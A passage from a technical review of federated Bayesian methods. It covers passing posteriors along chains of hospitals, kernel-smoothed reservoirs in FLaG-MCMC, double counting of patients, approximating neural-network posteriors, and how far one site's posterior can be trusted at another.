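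If a second site has equally informative data, the correct standard deviation for each parameter is 0.71, but the chain gives 0.61 because it drops the correlation between parameters. After ten such sites the correct figure is 0.32 and the chain gives 0.17, so the final estimate looks almost twice as precise as it is. A multivariate normal keeps the correlation and avoids this error completely when the posteriors are normal.

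### The outbreak study

Busch-Moreno and Kraemer (2024), in *Bayesian Approaches to Collaborative Data Analysis with Strict Privacy Restrictions*, compared the two options on incubation periods, the time from infection to first symptoms. They had in mind countries that can send each other a file but can't connect their computers or share records early in an outbreak. In one option, each site passes on a mean and standard deviation for each parameter, and the next site turns these into separate normal distributions, truncated to exclude impossible values. In the other, the site fits one multivariate normal to the whole posterior. The table gives the mean incubation period in days at the end of the chain, with its standard deviation in parentheses.

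| Data | Pooled analysis | Separate truncated normals | One multivariate normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, 500 patients at 12 sites | 9.06 (0.20) | 9.06 (0.18) | 9.01 (0.51) |
| H7N9 bird flu, non-fatal cases | 3.20 (0.22) | 3.39 (0.19) | 3.09 (0.37) |
| H7N9 bird flu, fatal cases | 3.61 (0.24) | 3.73 (0.22) | 3.40 (0.33) |
| COVID-19, 172 patients at 23 sites | 5.81 (0.22) | 5.72 (0.12) | 5.16 (0.05) |

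The separate normals come closer to the pooled result almost throughout, although theory suggests the multivariate normal should. The multivariate standard deviations are up to two and a half times too large in the first three rows and less than a quarter of the pooled value in the last. Errors in both directions suggest a problem with this implementation more than with multivariate normals in general. For the bird flu data, Busch-Moreno and Kraemer had to add a rescaling step to make the multivariate version converge.

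The COVID-19 row also shows how anyone receiving a posterior can check its precision against the number of patients. In the multivariate chain, the standard deviation between patients is 2.14 days. Estimating the mean with a standard deviation of 0.05 days would therefore take about (2.14/0.05)² ≈ 1,800 patients, but there were 172. The separate normals imply about 400, which is also too many. Unless the starting prior was very informative, a posterior that implies more patients than the data included contains an error.

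The pooled figure in that row is doubtful. The model describes incubation periods with a gamma distribution, and the prior restricted its rate parameter to between 1 and 2. The pooled estimate of the rate was 1.04, close to the lower limit. A later version of the study, *Sequential Federated Analysis of Early Outbreak Data Applied to Incubation Period Estimation* (Busch-Moreno and Kraemer, 2024), changed the priors. The estimated rate fell to 0.65, and the pooled mean rose by 0.38 days to 6.19 days. That increase is about four times the difference between the separate normals and the original pooled result.

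The later version drops the separate normals and compares the multivariate chain with a hierarchical meta-analysis, which lets the true mean vary between sites. For COVID-19, with the sites ordered from largest to smallest, the chain now gives 5.92 days (standard deviation 0.20) against 6.19 (0.27) for the pooled data, which is much better than before. For bird flu it gives 3.11 days against 3.40, a gap of more than two pooled standard deviations. The meta-analysis is closer to the pooled estimates for both diseases, at 6.28 days for COVID-19 and 3.51 for bird flu, but its standard deviations are two to four times the pooled ones.

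On simulated mpox data from 156 patients, the chain estimates a mean of 9.27 days (spread 0.27) and the pooled analysis 8.59 (0.42). Busch-Moreno and Kraemer simulated a mean of 8 days but then added a day to every interval, so 9 is a fairer target. Comparing against 8, they suggest that the chain may be overconfident and its estimate too high. The pooled analysis used tight priors centred near 7.8 days, which probably pulled its estimate down. The chain's narrow spread is reasonable if the sites really share one mean, because 156 patients with a standard deviation of 3 days determine a common mean to within about 0.24 days. Unlike the chain, the pooled model allows the mean to differ between sites.

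### Turning draws back into a density

Sending a list of posterior draws, or reservoir, avoids the normal approximation. But the next site needs a density to multiply by its likelihood, which the list alone does not provide. The site could instead weight each draw by its likelihood, but this could never produce values missing from the list, and after a few hand-overs a handful of draws would have nearly all the weight.

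Zhong, Ji and Zheng (2026), in *Graph-Enabled Efficient Federated Bayesian Modeling*, instead smooth the B draws with small bell curves, as in the previous section, here called kernels:

π̃(θ) = (1/B) Σ_b K_h(θ − m_b)

Here m_b is the centre of kernel b and h is the width of the kernels. In the ordinary version, the centres are the draws. The new site multiplies π̃ by its likelihood, samples a new reservoir from the product and returns it to a central server, which passes it to the next site. This method is called Federated Latent Graph MCMC (FLaG-MCMC). Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the standard way to sample from a posterior by taking many small random steps.

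Smoothing widens the distribution. In units where the posterior has a variance of 1, kernels of width h raise the variance to 1 + h². With a width of 0.2, the variance grows by 4% at each hand-over. If the new data added no information, the variance would be 1.04⁴⁰ ≈ 4.8 times too large after 40 hand-overs.

New data only partly offset the precision lost to smoothing. If 40 sites each contribute data of precision 1, pooling the data gives a precision of 40, but passing the posterior from site to site gives only 20.6, because smoothing divides the accumulated precision by 1.04 at each hand-over. This unintentionally discounts the older data, so the first site's data end up with 22% of their proper weight, while the last site's keep all of it. The precision can never exceed 26, however many sites join.

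The remedy is to pull the centres toward the mean of the draws, θ̄, before smoothing:

m_b = θ̄ + √(1 − h²) × (θ_b − θ̄)

With h = 0.2, the shrinkage multiplies each draw's distance from the mean by √0.96 ≈ 0.98. If the draws had a variance of 1, the kernel centres have a variance of 0.96 and the kernels add 0.04, which brings the total back to 1. In several dimensions, the kernels have a covariance proportional to that of the draws, so the correlations are preserved too.

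This moment-preserving shrinkage preserves the mean and covariance but not the rest of the distribution's shape. Each hand-over with h = 0.2 multiplies the skewness by 0.96^1.5 ≈ 0.94, so after 40 hand-overs with no new information, 9% of it would remain. A long chain therefore gradually turns a skewed reservoir into a normal one, which removes part of the reason for sending draws.

### Sampling with a graph

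A good reservoir is large, which makes π̃ slow to compute. An ordinary random-walk sampler has to evaluate all B kernels at every step. FLaG-MCMC avoids this by tracking one kernel at a time, called the anchor. It samples pairs (θ, b) in proportion to K_h(θ − m_b) × Lᵢ(θ). Summing over all anchors gives π̃(θ) × Lᵢ(θ), so discarding b leaves draws of θ from the intended posterior.

Before sampling, the site links each kernel to its nearest neighbours to form a graph. Each step then works as follows:

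1. With probability ρ the sampler picks a new anchor at random from the whole reservoir. Otherwise it picks one of the current anchor's neighbours.
2. It proposes a parameter value near the new anchor's centre.
3. It accepts or rejects the pair by the usual MCMC rule, which compares the kernel and likelihood at the old and new positions and corrects for how likely each proposal was.

Moves between neighbours explore one region efficiently, and random jumps let the sampler cross between separate peaks. Each step needs only two kernels, however large the reservoir is. The graph affects the sampler's speed but not the distribution it samples from.

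Zhong and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of sites, the chain with ordinary kernels converges to the pooled posterior as B grows, h shrinks to zero and Bhᵈ grows without limit, where d is the number of parameters. The last condition is hard to meet because Bhᵈ, which is roughly proportional to the number of draws within reach of one kernel, falls sharply as d increases.

### From Ohio to New York

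The first test imitates a study of opioid use disorder. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,500 people in Ohio and 1,500 in New York, with a logistic model for the risk of a fatal overdose. The coefficients were the same in both states, but each characteristic averaged +1 in Ohio and −1 in New York. The New York site received 10,000 draws from the Ohio posterior and smoothed them with ordinary kernels of width 0.04.

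The accuracy measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that the draws of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

| Coefficients | Distance from pooled, FLaG-MCMC | Distance from pooled, random walk | Seconds per step, FLaG-MCMC | Seconds per step, random walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
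| 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.018 | 0.11 |

The random walk samples from the same smoothed posterior, so the similar distances mean that using the graph does not reduce accuracy. The graph cuts the time for 10,000 steps from 18 minutes to about three, and the resulting draws are equivalent to two to three times as many independent draws as the random walk's. For the two coefficients reported, however, 5,000 draws are still equivalent to only 129 to 339 independent ones, which would be a small sample to pass on to a third state.

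It is harder to tell whether the accuracy is good. A distance over ten coefficients combines ten errors, but even after dividing by the square root of the number of coefficients, it rises from 0.014 to 0.051. Part of that rise may be sampling noise, since two finite sets of draws from the same distribution also lie some distance apart. Zhong and colleagues call the distances small without dividing them by the posterior's standard deviation. The kernel width also needs to be compared with the standard deviation. A width of 0.04 adds 4% to the variance of an Ohio coefficient if its standard deviation is 0.2, but 25% if it is 0.08.

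### Forty people in sequence

The second test uses real data and a much longer chain. The GLOBEM study collected phone and wearable data from participants over four years and surveyed them about depression. Zhong and colleagues treated each of 40 participants as a separate site, with three depression assessments per person. Their logistic model has 18 shared parameters: an intercept, 13 effects of behaviour such as sleep and time at home, three differences between years, and one parameter for how much people vary. Each participant's baseline stays local.

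They used shrinkage with a kernel width of 0.22 and a reservoir of a million draws. Without shrinkage, turning a posterior into the next prior 39 times at that width would have inflated the variance up to 6.3-fold. The 40 updates took 7.6 minutes in total on a laptop.

At every stage after the first, they measured how far, on average, each parameter's draws would have to move to match the pooled posterior, in units of the pooled standard deviation. The average over parameters and stages was 0.076, and the worst stage reached 0.115. By comparison, the gap for the coma score in Pazira's trauma example was more than one standard deviation. The error rose during the early stages and then levelled off, which is encouraging for long chains.

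This success probably occurred because the posterior stayed close to normal throughout. With 120 assessments and 18 parameters, the normal priors still strongly influenced the posterior, and shrinkage preserves the mean and covariance, which define a normal distribution. The convergence theorem does not explain the success. With 18 parameters and a width of 0.22, Bhᵈ is about 0.0000015, and raising it to 1 would take about 700 billion draws.

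If so, a fitted multivariate normal might have done just as well with 189 numbers per hand-over instead of 18 million. Zhong and colleagues did not include that comparison, which a hospital would most want to see before choosing between the two. Handing over after every participant is also a privacy risk in itself, because two successive reservoirs differ by one person's data.

### The same patients twice

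The chain formula has one likelihood factor for each data set. If two sites include the same patients, those patients' factor appears twice. With a weak prior, this leaves the estimate unchanged, so nothing looks wrong, but it halves the variance and makes the 95% interval 29% too short.

Partial overlap does less harm. If two hospitals have 100 patients each and share ten of them, the chain counts 200 patients instead of 190, and the variance comes out about 5% too small. The error can be more serious within a single hospital that updates its posterior every month. Each update must use only the new month's patients. If the analyst instead updates the previous posterior with all patients so far, then after 12 equal months the January patients have been counted 12 times and the December patients once. The posterior contains 78 months' worth of data instead of 12, and its standard deviation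 is 39% of what it should be.

Comparing the implied number of patients with the real one, as in the COVID-19 example, catches the monthly error because the hospital knows how many patients it has. It doesn't catch patients who appear at two hospitals, since each hospital counts them as its own. The only protection against that error is to send the posterior with a list of the sites, dates and registries it already covers. A site that finds an overlap can then leave those patients out before it fits the model.

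### A bad start

Later data sets can correct for an unlucky first one if its posterior accurately reflects its uncertainty. In one of Brand and colleagues' sequences with no true effect, the ninth data set was so skewed that every method found an effect, but later data sets had corrected the chained estimate by the end.

A wrong first posterior takes much longer to correct if it is also too narrow. Suppose the first of ten sites has 50 patients and reports a standard deviation one third of the correct size, perhaps because of a failed fit. Its posterior then has the weight of 450 patients. After nine more sites with 50 patients each, half of the first site's error remains, compared with a tenth if the standard deviation had been correct.

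Busch-Moreno and Kraemer warn that a very broad starting prior, such as one that treats every value from 0 to 100 as equally likely, has a strong influence when the sites are small and can distort the result at the last site.

A receiving site can check for conflict with the inherited posterior by also fitting its own data with a weak prior and comparing the results. Slow sampling may be another sign of conflict. Zhong and colleagues' upper bound on the number of steps their sampler needs grows with the ratio of the highest likelihood to the average likelihood over the inherited posterior. That ratio is large when the new data strongly support values the reservoir barely covers, but it can also be large because the new data are very informative. Slow sampling is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't establish a conflict. Widening the inherited posterior would limit the damage from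 bad evidence, but it would also weaken the good evidence.

### When a variable changes its meaning

A chain assumes that each parameter means the same thing at every site. Wurpts and colleagues' example meets this condition unusually well, because all four surveys asked the same questions of the same kind of students. Differences between surveys accounted for only 0.05% of the variation in drinking and 0.7% of the variation in grades. Busch-Moreno and Kraemer note that a site can break the chain if it adapts the model by adding or omitting parameters.

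If one hospital records age in years and the next in decades, the change is easy to spot, because the age coefficient becomes ten times as large and conflicts sharply with the earlier posterior. A switch from counting complications within 30 days to counting them within 90 is harder to notice, because the complication rate could also rise if the patients were sicker. Adding a predictor also changes the meaning of the other coefficients. In logistic regression this happens even if the new predictor is unrelated to the others, so the posterior for a treatment effect adjusted only for age is not a suitable prior for one adjusted for age and smoking.

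Problems at one site, such as a different definition, are harder to find afterwards in the chain layout. In the parallel layout, the coordinator sees every site's estimate side by side, so a hospital with a different definition stands out. In a chain, each site sees only the combined posterior so far, and an odd result is absorbed into it once the next site adds its data. Keeping the posterior from every stage helps, because the analyst can then trace a sudden shift to the site where it happened. Keeping each site's separate fit is better still, because the analyst can then leave out the odd site and recombine the rest without asking every hospital to refit its model.

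## Passing on the posterior of a neural network

The posterior of a regression with five coefficients can be stored in 20 numbers. The neural networks that hospitals use for scans and long series of measurements have thousands or millions of parameters, called weights. Sites can still multiply their posteriors or pass one on as a prior, but only with much cruder approximations. Most of the methods that work well require many rounds of communication with each site.

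### Why the regression formulas don't carry over

The obvious obstacle is the size of the precision matrix. In *Partitioned Variational Inference*, Ashman, Bui and colleagues (2022) predict deaths in intensive care with a network of about 38,000 weights (714 inputs and two layers of 50 hidden units). The precision matrix of its posterior would have about 735 million distinct entries and take up 2.9 gigabytes. For MobileNet, a small image network with 3.3 million weights, the matrix would take up about 22 terabytes. The coordinator would also have to invert the matrix, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of weights.

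The shape of the posterior is a worse problem, because no amount of storage fixes it. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orderings, and each gives an equally high peak in the posterior.

Averaging two good networks can therefore give a useless one. Suppose the input is a patient's temperature minus the normal temperature, and both fever and low temperature raise the risk. In hospital A's network, the first hidden unit has an incoming weight of +1 and responds to fever, while the second has a weight of −1 and responds to low temperature. Hospital B's network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both incoming weights average to zero, so the averaged network predicts the same risk at every temperature.

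Multiplying posteriors makes this worse. If each hospital reports its weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the product is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.07. The coordinator gets a useless network whose weights appear more certain than those either hospital reported.

Ordinary federated learning limits the problem by returning all sites to the same weights each round, before their models drift far apart. This is a large part of why it needs so many rounds.

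### A separate normal for every weight

The standard substitute for the full matrix is an independent normal distribution for each weight. A site then sends two numbers per weight, or about 0.3 megabytes for the mortality network.

Sites usually fit these normals by variational inference, which searches a chosen family of distributions for the member q closest to the posterior. In practice it maximizes

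E_q[log likelihood] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the average fit to the data over weights drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. Fitting q used to require special training code. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) uses an optimizer called IVON, which fits the normal distributions during training without changing the network or its loss function. In *A Secure and Private Distributed Bayesian Federated Learning Design* by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), each device sends a mean and standard deviation for each weight directly to neighbouring devices, without a coordinator, and the neighbours build their next prior from them.

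Independent normals ignore the correlations between weights, which leads to the false precision described in the previous section. They also have a problem specific to neural networks, which Ashman and colleagues found when training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As training went on, more and more weights reverted to their prior and the predictions got worse. Stopping early largely avoided this.

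Ashman and colleagues also used BFI's one-shot method to combine the sites' normal distributions. This method did poorly on the digits even when every site had a random share of the same images, because the sites' fits converged to different peaks of the posterior.

### Letting each site refine its own factor

Partitioned variational inference (PVI), which Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Partitioned Variational Inference*, first proposed, gives sites a chance to correct their contributions. Site k keeps a factor tₖ, a normal-shaped approximation of its own likelihood, and the shared posterior is

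q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × t₁(θ) × … × t_K(θ)

where p is the prior. All factors start at 1. Each update then runs as follows:

1. The coordinator sends q to a site.
2. The site divides q by its own factor, which leaves the prior and the other sites' factors, and multiplies the result by its exact likelihood.
3. It fits a new q to this product by variational inference.
4. It works out the factor that would produce the new q and sends the coordinator the change, which the coordinator multiplies into the shared posterior.

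With independent normals, each message, in either direction, contains two numbers per weight. The division in step 2 stops a site from counting its patients again on every visit. When Ashman and colleagues tested a version without this division, the posterior became too narrow, as it does when a hospital re-enters January's patients every month.

If the updates converge, q is a local optimum of the variational fit to the pooled data. For the two hospitals with one and five deaths among 20 patients each, BFI's one-shot combination gave a death rate of 18.7%. With a flat prior and normal factors for the log-odds, PVI converges to a posterior whose mean death rate is 15.0%, exactly the pooled rate.

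The updates are not guaranteed to converge. When all sites update at once, they can all correct the same error and overshoot, so the coordinator applies only a fraction of each change. Updating one site at a time usually avoids overshooting, but the other sites have to wait.

The medical test used 42,276 intensive care stays from the MIMIC-III database. Ashman and colleagues split them into five dissimilar groups to imitate hospitals with different patients. PVI eventually predicted deaths about as well as a variational fit to the pooled data, for both a logistic model and the 38,000-weight network, though the network improved less smoothly. In a much harder test, each of 100 sites had 600 images of handwritten digits, covering only two different digits. When all sites updated together, the coordinator could apply only 2.5% of each change, and the final error rate of 3% was worse than the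 pooled fit's.

Those results are several years old, and newer work focuses on the method's weak points. *Federated ADMM from Bayesian Duality* (2025) points out that PVI in its basic form has no learning rate, the setting that limits the size of each step, and adds one to all three updates of a related algorithm. Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2025) extend PVI to cope with a wrong prior or likelihood in *Federated Generalised Variational Inference*. Heikkilä, Ashman and Turner (2022) had already added formal privacy protection in *Differentially private partitioned variational inference*.

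### Expectation propagation and the posterior server

Expectation propagation uses the same factors but changes step 3. The new normal distribution has to match the mean and variance of the product, and the site can estimate both from posterior draws. A variational fit tends to cover only one peak and understate the spread, while a normal distribution with the matched variance covers several peaks and the low-probability regions between them.

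Hasenclever, Webb and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Bayesian Learning with Stochastic Natural Gradient Expectation Propagation*, built a system around this idea, with a "posterior server" that holds the current posterior. Each site samples continuously and sends the server the change in its factor without waiting for the others. Sites normally sent updates every ten sampling steps, but sending them every 100 did little harm. Because each site has its own factor and its own draws, the system does not need to constantly pull it back to a common set of weights.

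Ordinary expectation propagation was unstable on neural networks because the estimated means and variances were too noisy. Hasenclever and colleagues derived a version that provably converges, but they had to impose a minimum variance because approximating the posterior with independent normals made the variance estimates too small. On a 20-layer digit-recognition network with data split over eight sites, their method was about one percentage point more accurate than two ordinary distributed methods. They made these predictions from the posterior mean alone and left the quality of the uncertainty estimates to future work. *Federated Learning as Variational Inference* later adapted expectation propagation to federated learning.

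### Sending a direction instead of a matrix

Federated posterior averaging uses the sites' precision matrices without anyone having to send one. If site k's posterior is normal with mean μₖ and precision matrix Aₖ, and the prior is flat, the pooled peak is the point θ where

Σₖ Aₖ(θ − μₖ) = 0

In *Federated Learning via Posterior Averaging* (Al-Shedivat, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2020), each site sends only the vector Aₖ(θ − μₖ), which has one number per weight. The coordinator adds up the vectors, moves θ a step in the opposite direction and sends it out again, so a round needs no more traffic than plain averaging. Each site estimates its mean μₖ and precision matrix Aₖ from a few posterior draws, using a shortcut that avoids writing out the matrix.

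Suppose two sites of equal size estimate a single weight, one as 0 with precision 1 and the other as 1 with precision 9. The pooled estimate is 0.9. Plain averaging with long local training gives 0.5, because it in effect assumes the same precision at every site. The method corrects this, but it uses the uncertainty only to find a better network, then discards it and returns a single set of weights.

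### Merging once, weighted by curvature

BFI uses a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centered at the posterior's peak. A one-shot scheme for a neural network can keep BFI's formula and simplify the precision matrix. Each site can send only the diagonal of its matrix, or a compact version for each layer. The table compares how much data sites send for a network with d weights.

| Method | Numbers to a site, per round | Numbers from a site, per round | Rounds |
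| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | d | d | Usually many |
| Partitioned variational inference | 2d | 2d | A few to many |
| Posterior server | 2d | 2d | Many, at each site's own pace |
| Federated posterior averaging | d | d | Many |
| Curvature-weighted merging, diagonal | None | 2d | One |

From the curvature, the coordinator can tell which weights a site's data determine well, but not that the first hidden unit at one hospital has the same function as the second at another. This kind of merging therefore needs networks that are already aligned.

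### Why a network forgets earlier hospitals

Variational continual learning applies the chain layout to networks, with a variational fit at each site. With independent normals, moving the mean of weight j from its old value mⱼ to μⱼ adds a penalty of (μⱼ − mⱼ)²/(2sⱼ²), where sⱼ is its old standard deviation. The penalty is therefore larger for weights that earlier data determined more precisely. A running Laplace approximation uses a similar penalty, ½(θ − θ̂)'A(θ − θ̂), where θ̂ is the peak of the old posterior, and adds each new data set's curvature to A. For networks A is usually diagonal, so each site sends only two numbers per weight, and sends them once.

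The penalties constrain each weight separately, but predictions depend on combinations of weights. Suppose the first hospital's predictions depend on the sum of two weights, a and b. Its data determine the sum as 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but barely constrain the difference. The fit has a = b = 1, and both methods give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.1. The second hospital's data then strongly favour a = 3 and contain no information about b. With the full posterior, b would move to −1 to keep the sum at 2. With independent normals, the penalty on b doesn't depend on a, so b stays at 1. The sum rises to almost 4, and the network no longer works for the first hospital's patients.

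A full precision matrix would prevent this failure, but only near the old peak, where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Large changes in the weights take the network out of that region, and the errors add up with every hand-over.

Ashman and colleagues show that variational continual learning is the same as PVI stopped after one visit to each site. They compared the two on three financial data sets, each divided among ten sites. When the sites' data differed, the single pass predicted worse than PVI, and its final performance varied widely between runs because it gave more weight to the last site visited. When digit data were divided randomly among sites, the single pass did reasonably well, but further visits still improved its predictions. Hospitals that can run an analysis more than once should therefore revisit the early sites instead of relying on the penalty.

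### Giving each site its own network

More recent methods drop the assumption that one set of weights suits every site. *FedHB* (Kim and Hospedales, 2025) describes a hierarchical model in which each site has its own weights, drawn from a shared normal distribution. The coordinator sends out the mean and variance of that distribution, two numbers per weight. Each site then trains its network with a penalty for moving away from the mean. The penalty is weaker for weights that vary more between sites. Each site returns its trained weights, one number per weight, and the coordinator uses them to update the mean and variance.

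Kim and Hospedales divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, among 100 sites with 500 training images each. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model when all sites took part in every round. Each site made 320 passes through its data, synchronizing after every pass or every ten. FedProx is plain averaging plus a penalty for moving the weights. The penalty is the same for every weight, so it uses no information about uncertainty.

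| Sites | Rounds | Plain averaging | FedProx | Federated posterior averaging | Hierarchical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More alike | 320 | 47.4% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 57.8% |
| More alike | 32 | 28.8% | 27.4% | 28.9% | 29.5% |
| Less alike | 320 | 37.1% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 50.4% |
| Less alike | 32 | 17.4% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 22.9% |

The hierarchical model is clearly better with 320 rounds. With 32 rounds, all the methods lose between a third and more than half of their accuracy, and the advantage over federated posterior averaging nearly vanishes. That is discouraging for hospitals, where every round takes staff time. Among the less similar sites, FedProx alone achieves more than half of the hierarchical model's gain over plain averaging at 320 rounds, so much of the benefit comes from simply restraining the sites. The gap also narrows from 13 percentage points to about six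 in the same setting once a new site tunes the model to its own data.

These are gains in accuracy, from which a hospital can learn little about whether the predicted probabilities are right. The spread of each site's posterior is fixed here at a small constant, so the model learns how much sites differ but not how uncertain each site's estimates are.

Two more papers share a prior instead of a single network. *Harnessing Heterogeneous Statistical Strength for Personalized Federated Learning via Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (Thapa and Li, 2025) argues that ad hoc merging of site posteriors biases the shared model. *Personalized Federated Learning of Probabilistic Models* (Boroujeni, Krause and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) shares a distribution over priors and reports well-calibrated predictions.

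### Sending compressed data instead of weights

It is hard to choose a sensible prior for thousands of weights that have no individual meaning. A martingale posterior avoids the choice by starting from a model that predicts further data from the data observed. The analyst generates imaginary cases from this model, refits the network to the real and imaginary cases together, and repeats this many times. Each refit counts as one posterior draw. The draws vary widely if unseen cases could still change the fit.

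*Federated Martingale Posterior Sampling* (Zhang, Zecchin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a one-shot method. Each site uses a learned function to compress its data into a small set of artificial points, called embeddings, and uploads them. The coordinator generates the imaginary cases and does all the refitting itself, so it never has to match hidden units from networks trained at different sites.

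Their main test divides images evenly among similar sites. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and for 20 of the categories in CIFAR-100. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so 0.2 means the two differ by 20 percentage points on average.

| Method | Kilobytes per site (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy, 10 categories | Calibration error | Accuracy, 20 categories | Calibration error |
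| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site's own network | None | 57.4% | 0.085 | 57.4% | 0.180 |
| Plain one-shot averaging | 5.1 | 74.1% | 0.213 | 68.4% | 0.316 |
| Layer-wise Laplace merging | 38.4 | 73.5% | 0.171 | 69.2% | 0.263 |
| Averaged posterior draws | 51.2 | 73.6% | 0.161 | 69.5% | 0.246 |
| Federated martingale posterior | 15.5 | 78.9% | 0.057 | 70.3% | 0.042 |
| Ordinary network on pooled data | None | 78.6% | 0.073 | 70.3% | 0.050 |

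The martingale method matched the pooled network in accuracy and calibration. In a further test with dissimilar sites, it was again the best of the one-shot methods on both.

The task is easier than merging whole networks, however, because Zhang and colleagues passed every image through a feature extractor that they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. The 5.1 kilobytes for plain averaging are enough for 1,280 numbers, which suggests that the sites trained only one layer on top, with no hidden units to reorder. The compression function also has to learn from related tasks for which the coordinator holds pooled data, and a group of hospitals might not have such data. Privacy is another concern, because the uploaded artificial points are made from patients' data and may be closer to the records than weights are. Zhang and colleagues leave formal privacy guarantees to future work.

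### When the extra numbers are worth sending

Doctors need calibrated probabilities, because a predicted risk of 30% is misleading if 50% of such patients die. In Zhang and colleagues' test, sending Laplace approximations or posterior draws reduced calibration error by 17 to 24% compared with plain averaging, and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. This gain is real but modest, and it requires sending seven to ten times as much data. The merged models were still worse calibrated than one site's own network, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them on its own patients. It can do this by fitting a single scaling factor to held-out cases. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a recalibrated plain average in the comparison, and it might have done just as well.

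There is little medical evidence. The MIMIC-III test shows that PVI can come close to a pooled Bayesian fit when hospitals have different patients, but Ashman and colleagues compared it only with other Bayesian methods, so the test doesn't show whether PVI beats plain averaging. If sites can manage repeated rounds and need a posterior at the end, PVI is the best-supported choice here. If they only need accurate predictions, a simple penalty such as FedProx's is a sensible first step before trying anything more elaborate.

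For a single exchange, hospitals can often avoid the problem by agreeing on an existing feature extractor and training only the last layer. For a yes-or-no outcome, that layer is a logistic regression. With 128 features and an intercept, a site's estimate and precision matrix contain 8,514 numbers, or 34 kilobytes, and BFI can combine them across sites. But by the rule of ten events per predictor, each site would need 1,280 deaths to fit 128 features, so most hospitals would have to use fewer features or a strong prior.

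## Deciding how far to trust another site's posterior

The formulas for combining posteriors and for passing them down a chain assume that all sites share the same true parameter values, which is rarely exactly true of hospitals. An outside posterior still makes the local estimate more accurate if the hospitals differ a little, but if they differ a lot, it makes the estimate less accurate than one from local data alone. Machine learning researchers call this negative transfer.

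### How sites differ

Jonker and colleagues work out how several kinds of difference between hospitals affect BFI. The table covers these differences and two others that cause trouble in practice: variables that sites define differently and variables that a site never recorded.

| Difference | Effect on a transferred posterior | Check from summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient mix | None on the coefficients, if the model is right | Compare means and standard deviations of the predictors |
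| Baseline risk | Biases the intercept, and other coefficients if sites must share one intercept | Compare intercepts |
| Effect of a predictor | Biases that coefficient | Compare coefficients |
| Scatter around the predictions | Mainly makes the standard deviations wrong | Compare residual variances |
| Variable with one value per site | Its effect ends up in the intercept | Look for a standard deviation of zero |
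| Definition of a variable | Biases its coefficient, or the intercept if it is the outcome | Odd values are a clue, but only documentation settles it |
| Variable not recorded | Changes the meaning of the other coefficients | Compare the lists of coefficients |

Differences in patient mix are the easiest to see and usually the least harmful. A regression describes how the outcome depends on age, not how many old patients there are, so a hospital with older patients can still estimate the same age effect. Differences in patient mix can even make estimates more accurate. In a simulation by Jonker and colleagues of four sites with 50 to 100 patients, the mean squared error of one coefficient fell from 0.146 to 0.099 when the sites' predictors had different distributions.

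Using another site's posterior only works if the model has the right shape. Suppose risk rises with the square of age and every hospital fits a straight line. A hospital whose patients are around 40 will then find a slope a little more than half as steep as one whose patients are around 70, even though age affects risk the same way in both.

A difference in baseline risk between sites can distort the estimate of a coefficient that is the same at both. Suppose each extra decade of age adds one day to a hospital stay. Patients at hospital A average 50 years old and five days in hospital, while those at hospital B average 70 years old and nine days. Age explains two of the four days between them, and something else about hospital B explains the other two. If the hospitals are equally large, ages have a standard deviation of 10 years in both, and the model has one intercept, the combined fit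 gives 1.5 days per decade instead of one. Pooling the patient records and fitting one intercept gives the same wrong estimate.

Jonker and colleagues give a fuller example with the 1,000 simulated nurses that Pazira also used. This time each nurse stays in their own hospital, and average stress varies from 3.6 to 5.8 between the 25 hospitals. With stress rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, combining the fits as if all hospitals were alike gives an intercept of 0.52, against 0.33 in the pooled fit, a gap of almost three pooled standard deviations. The coefficients for age, gender and experience move by less than 0.7 standard deviations, but their standard deviations in the combined fit are about a third smaller than in the pooled fit. Each hospital's intercept absorbs its stress level, so the local fits contain only the scatter within hospitals. Jonker and colleagues report that the gaps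 nearly disappear once the model allows for hospital size.

### Testing for differences

The coordinator can compare a coefficient at two sites without any new data. If site k reports β̂ₖ with standard deviation sₖ, the 95% interval for the difference between sites k and l is

(β̂ₖ − β̂ₗ) ± 1.96 × √(sₖ² + sₗ²)

An interval that excludes zero suggests a real difference. Jonker and colleagues also compare each site with the combined estimate from all the others, which is more sensitive when only one hospital is unusual. Intercepts need care because they describe a patient whose predictors are all zero, which means a newborn unless the sites center age on an agreed value.

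With 25 hospitals and five coefficients, comparing each hospital with the rest gives 125 intervals, and about six will exclude zero by chance. For small hospitals, missing a real difference is the more dangerous error, because their intervals are so wide that they include zero even when the difference matters.

The interval also doesn't show why the intercepts differ. A site's intercept may be high because its patients are sicker, in which case the model should let intercepts vary by site. It may also be high because the site counted complications over a longer period, in which case a new fit with the right definition is needed.

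### Letting some parameters differ

BFI can keep chosen parameters separate for each site and share the rest. Write γ for the shared coefficients and βₖ for site k's own, such as its intercept. With weak priors, the coordinator inverts the precision matrix Âₖ to get a covariance matrix, keeps only the rows and columns for γ, and inverts that smaller matrix to get a weight Sₖ. Maximizing the sum of the sites' quadratics then gives

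γ̂ = (Σₖ Sₖ)⁻¹ Σₖ Sₖ γ̂ₖ

β̃ₖ = β̂ₖ + Cₖ Sₖ (γ̂ − γ̂ₖ)

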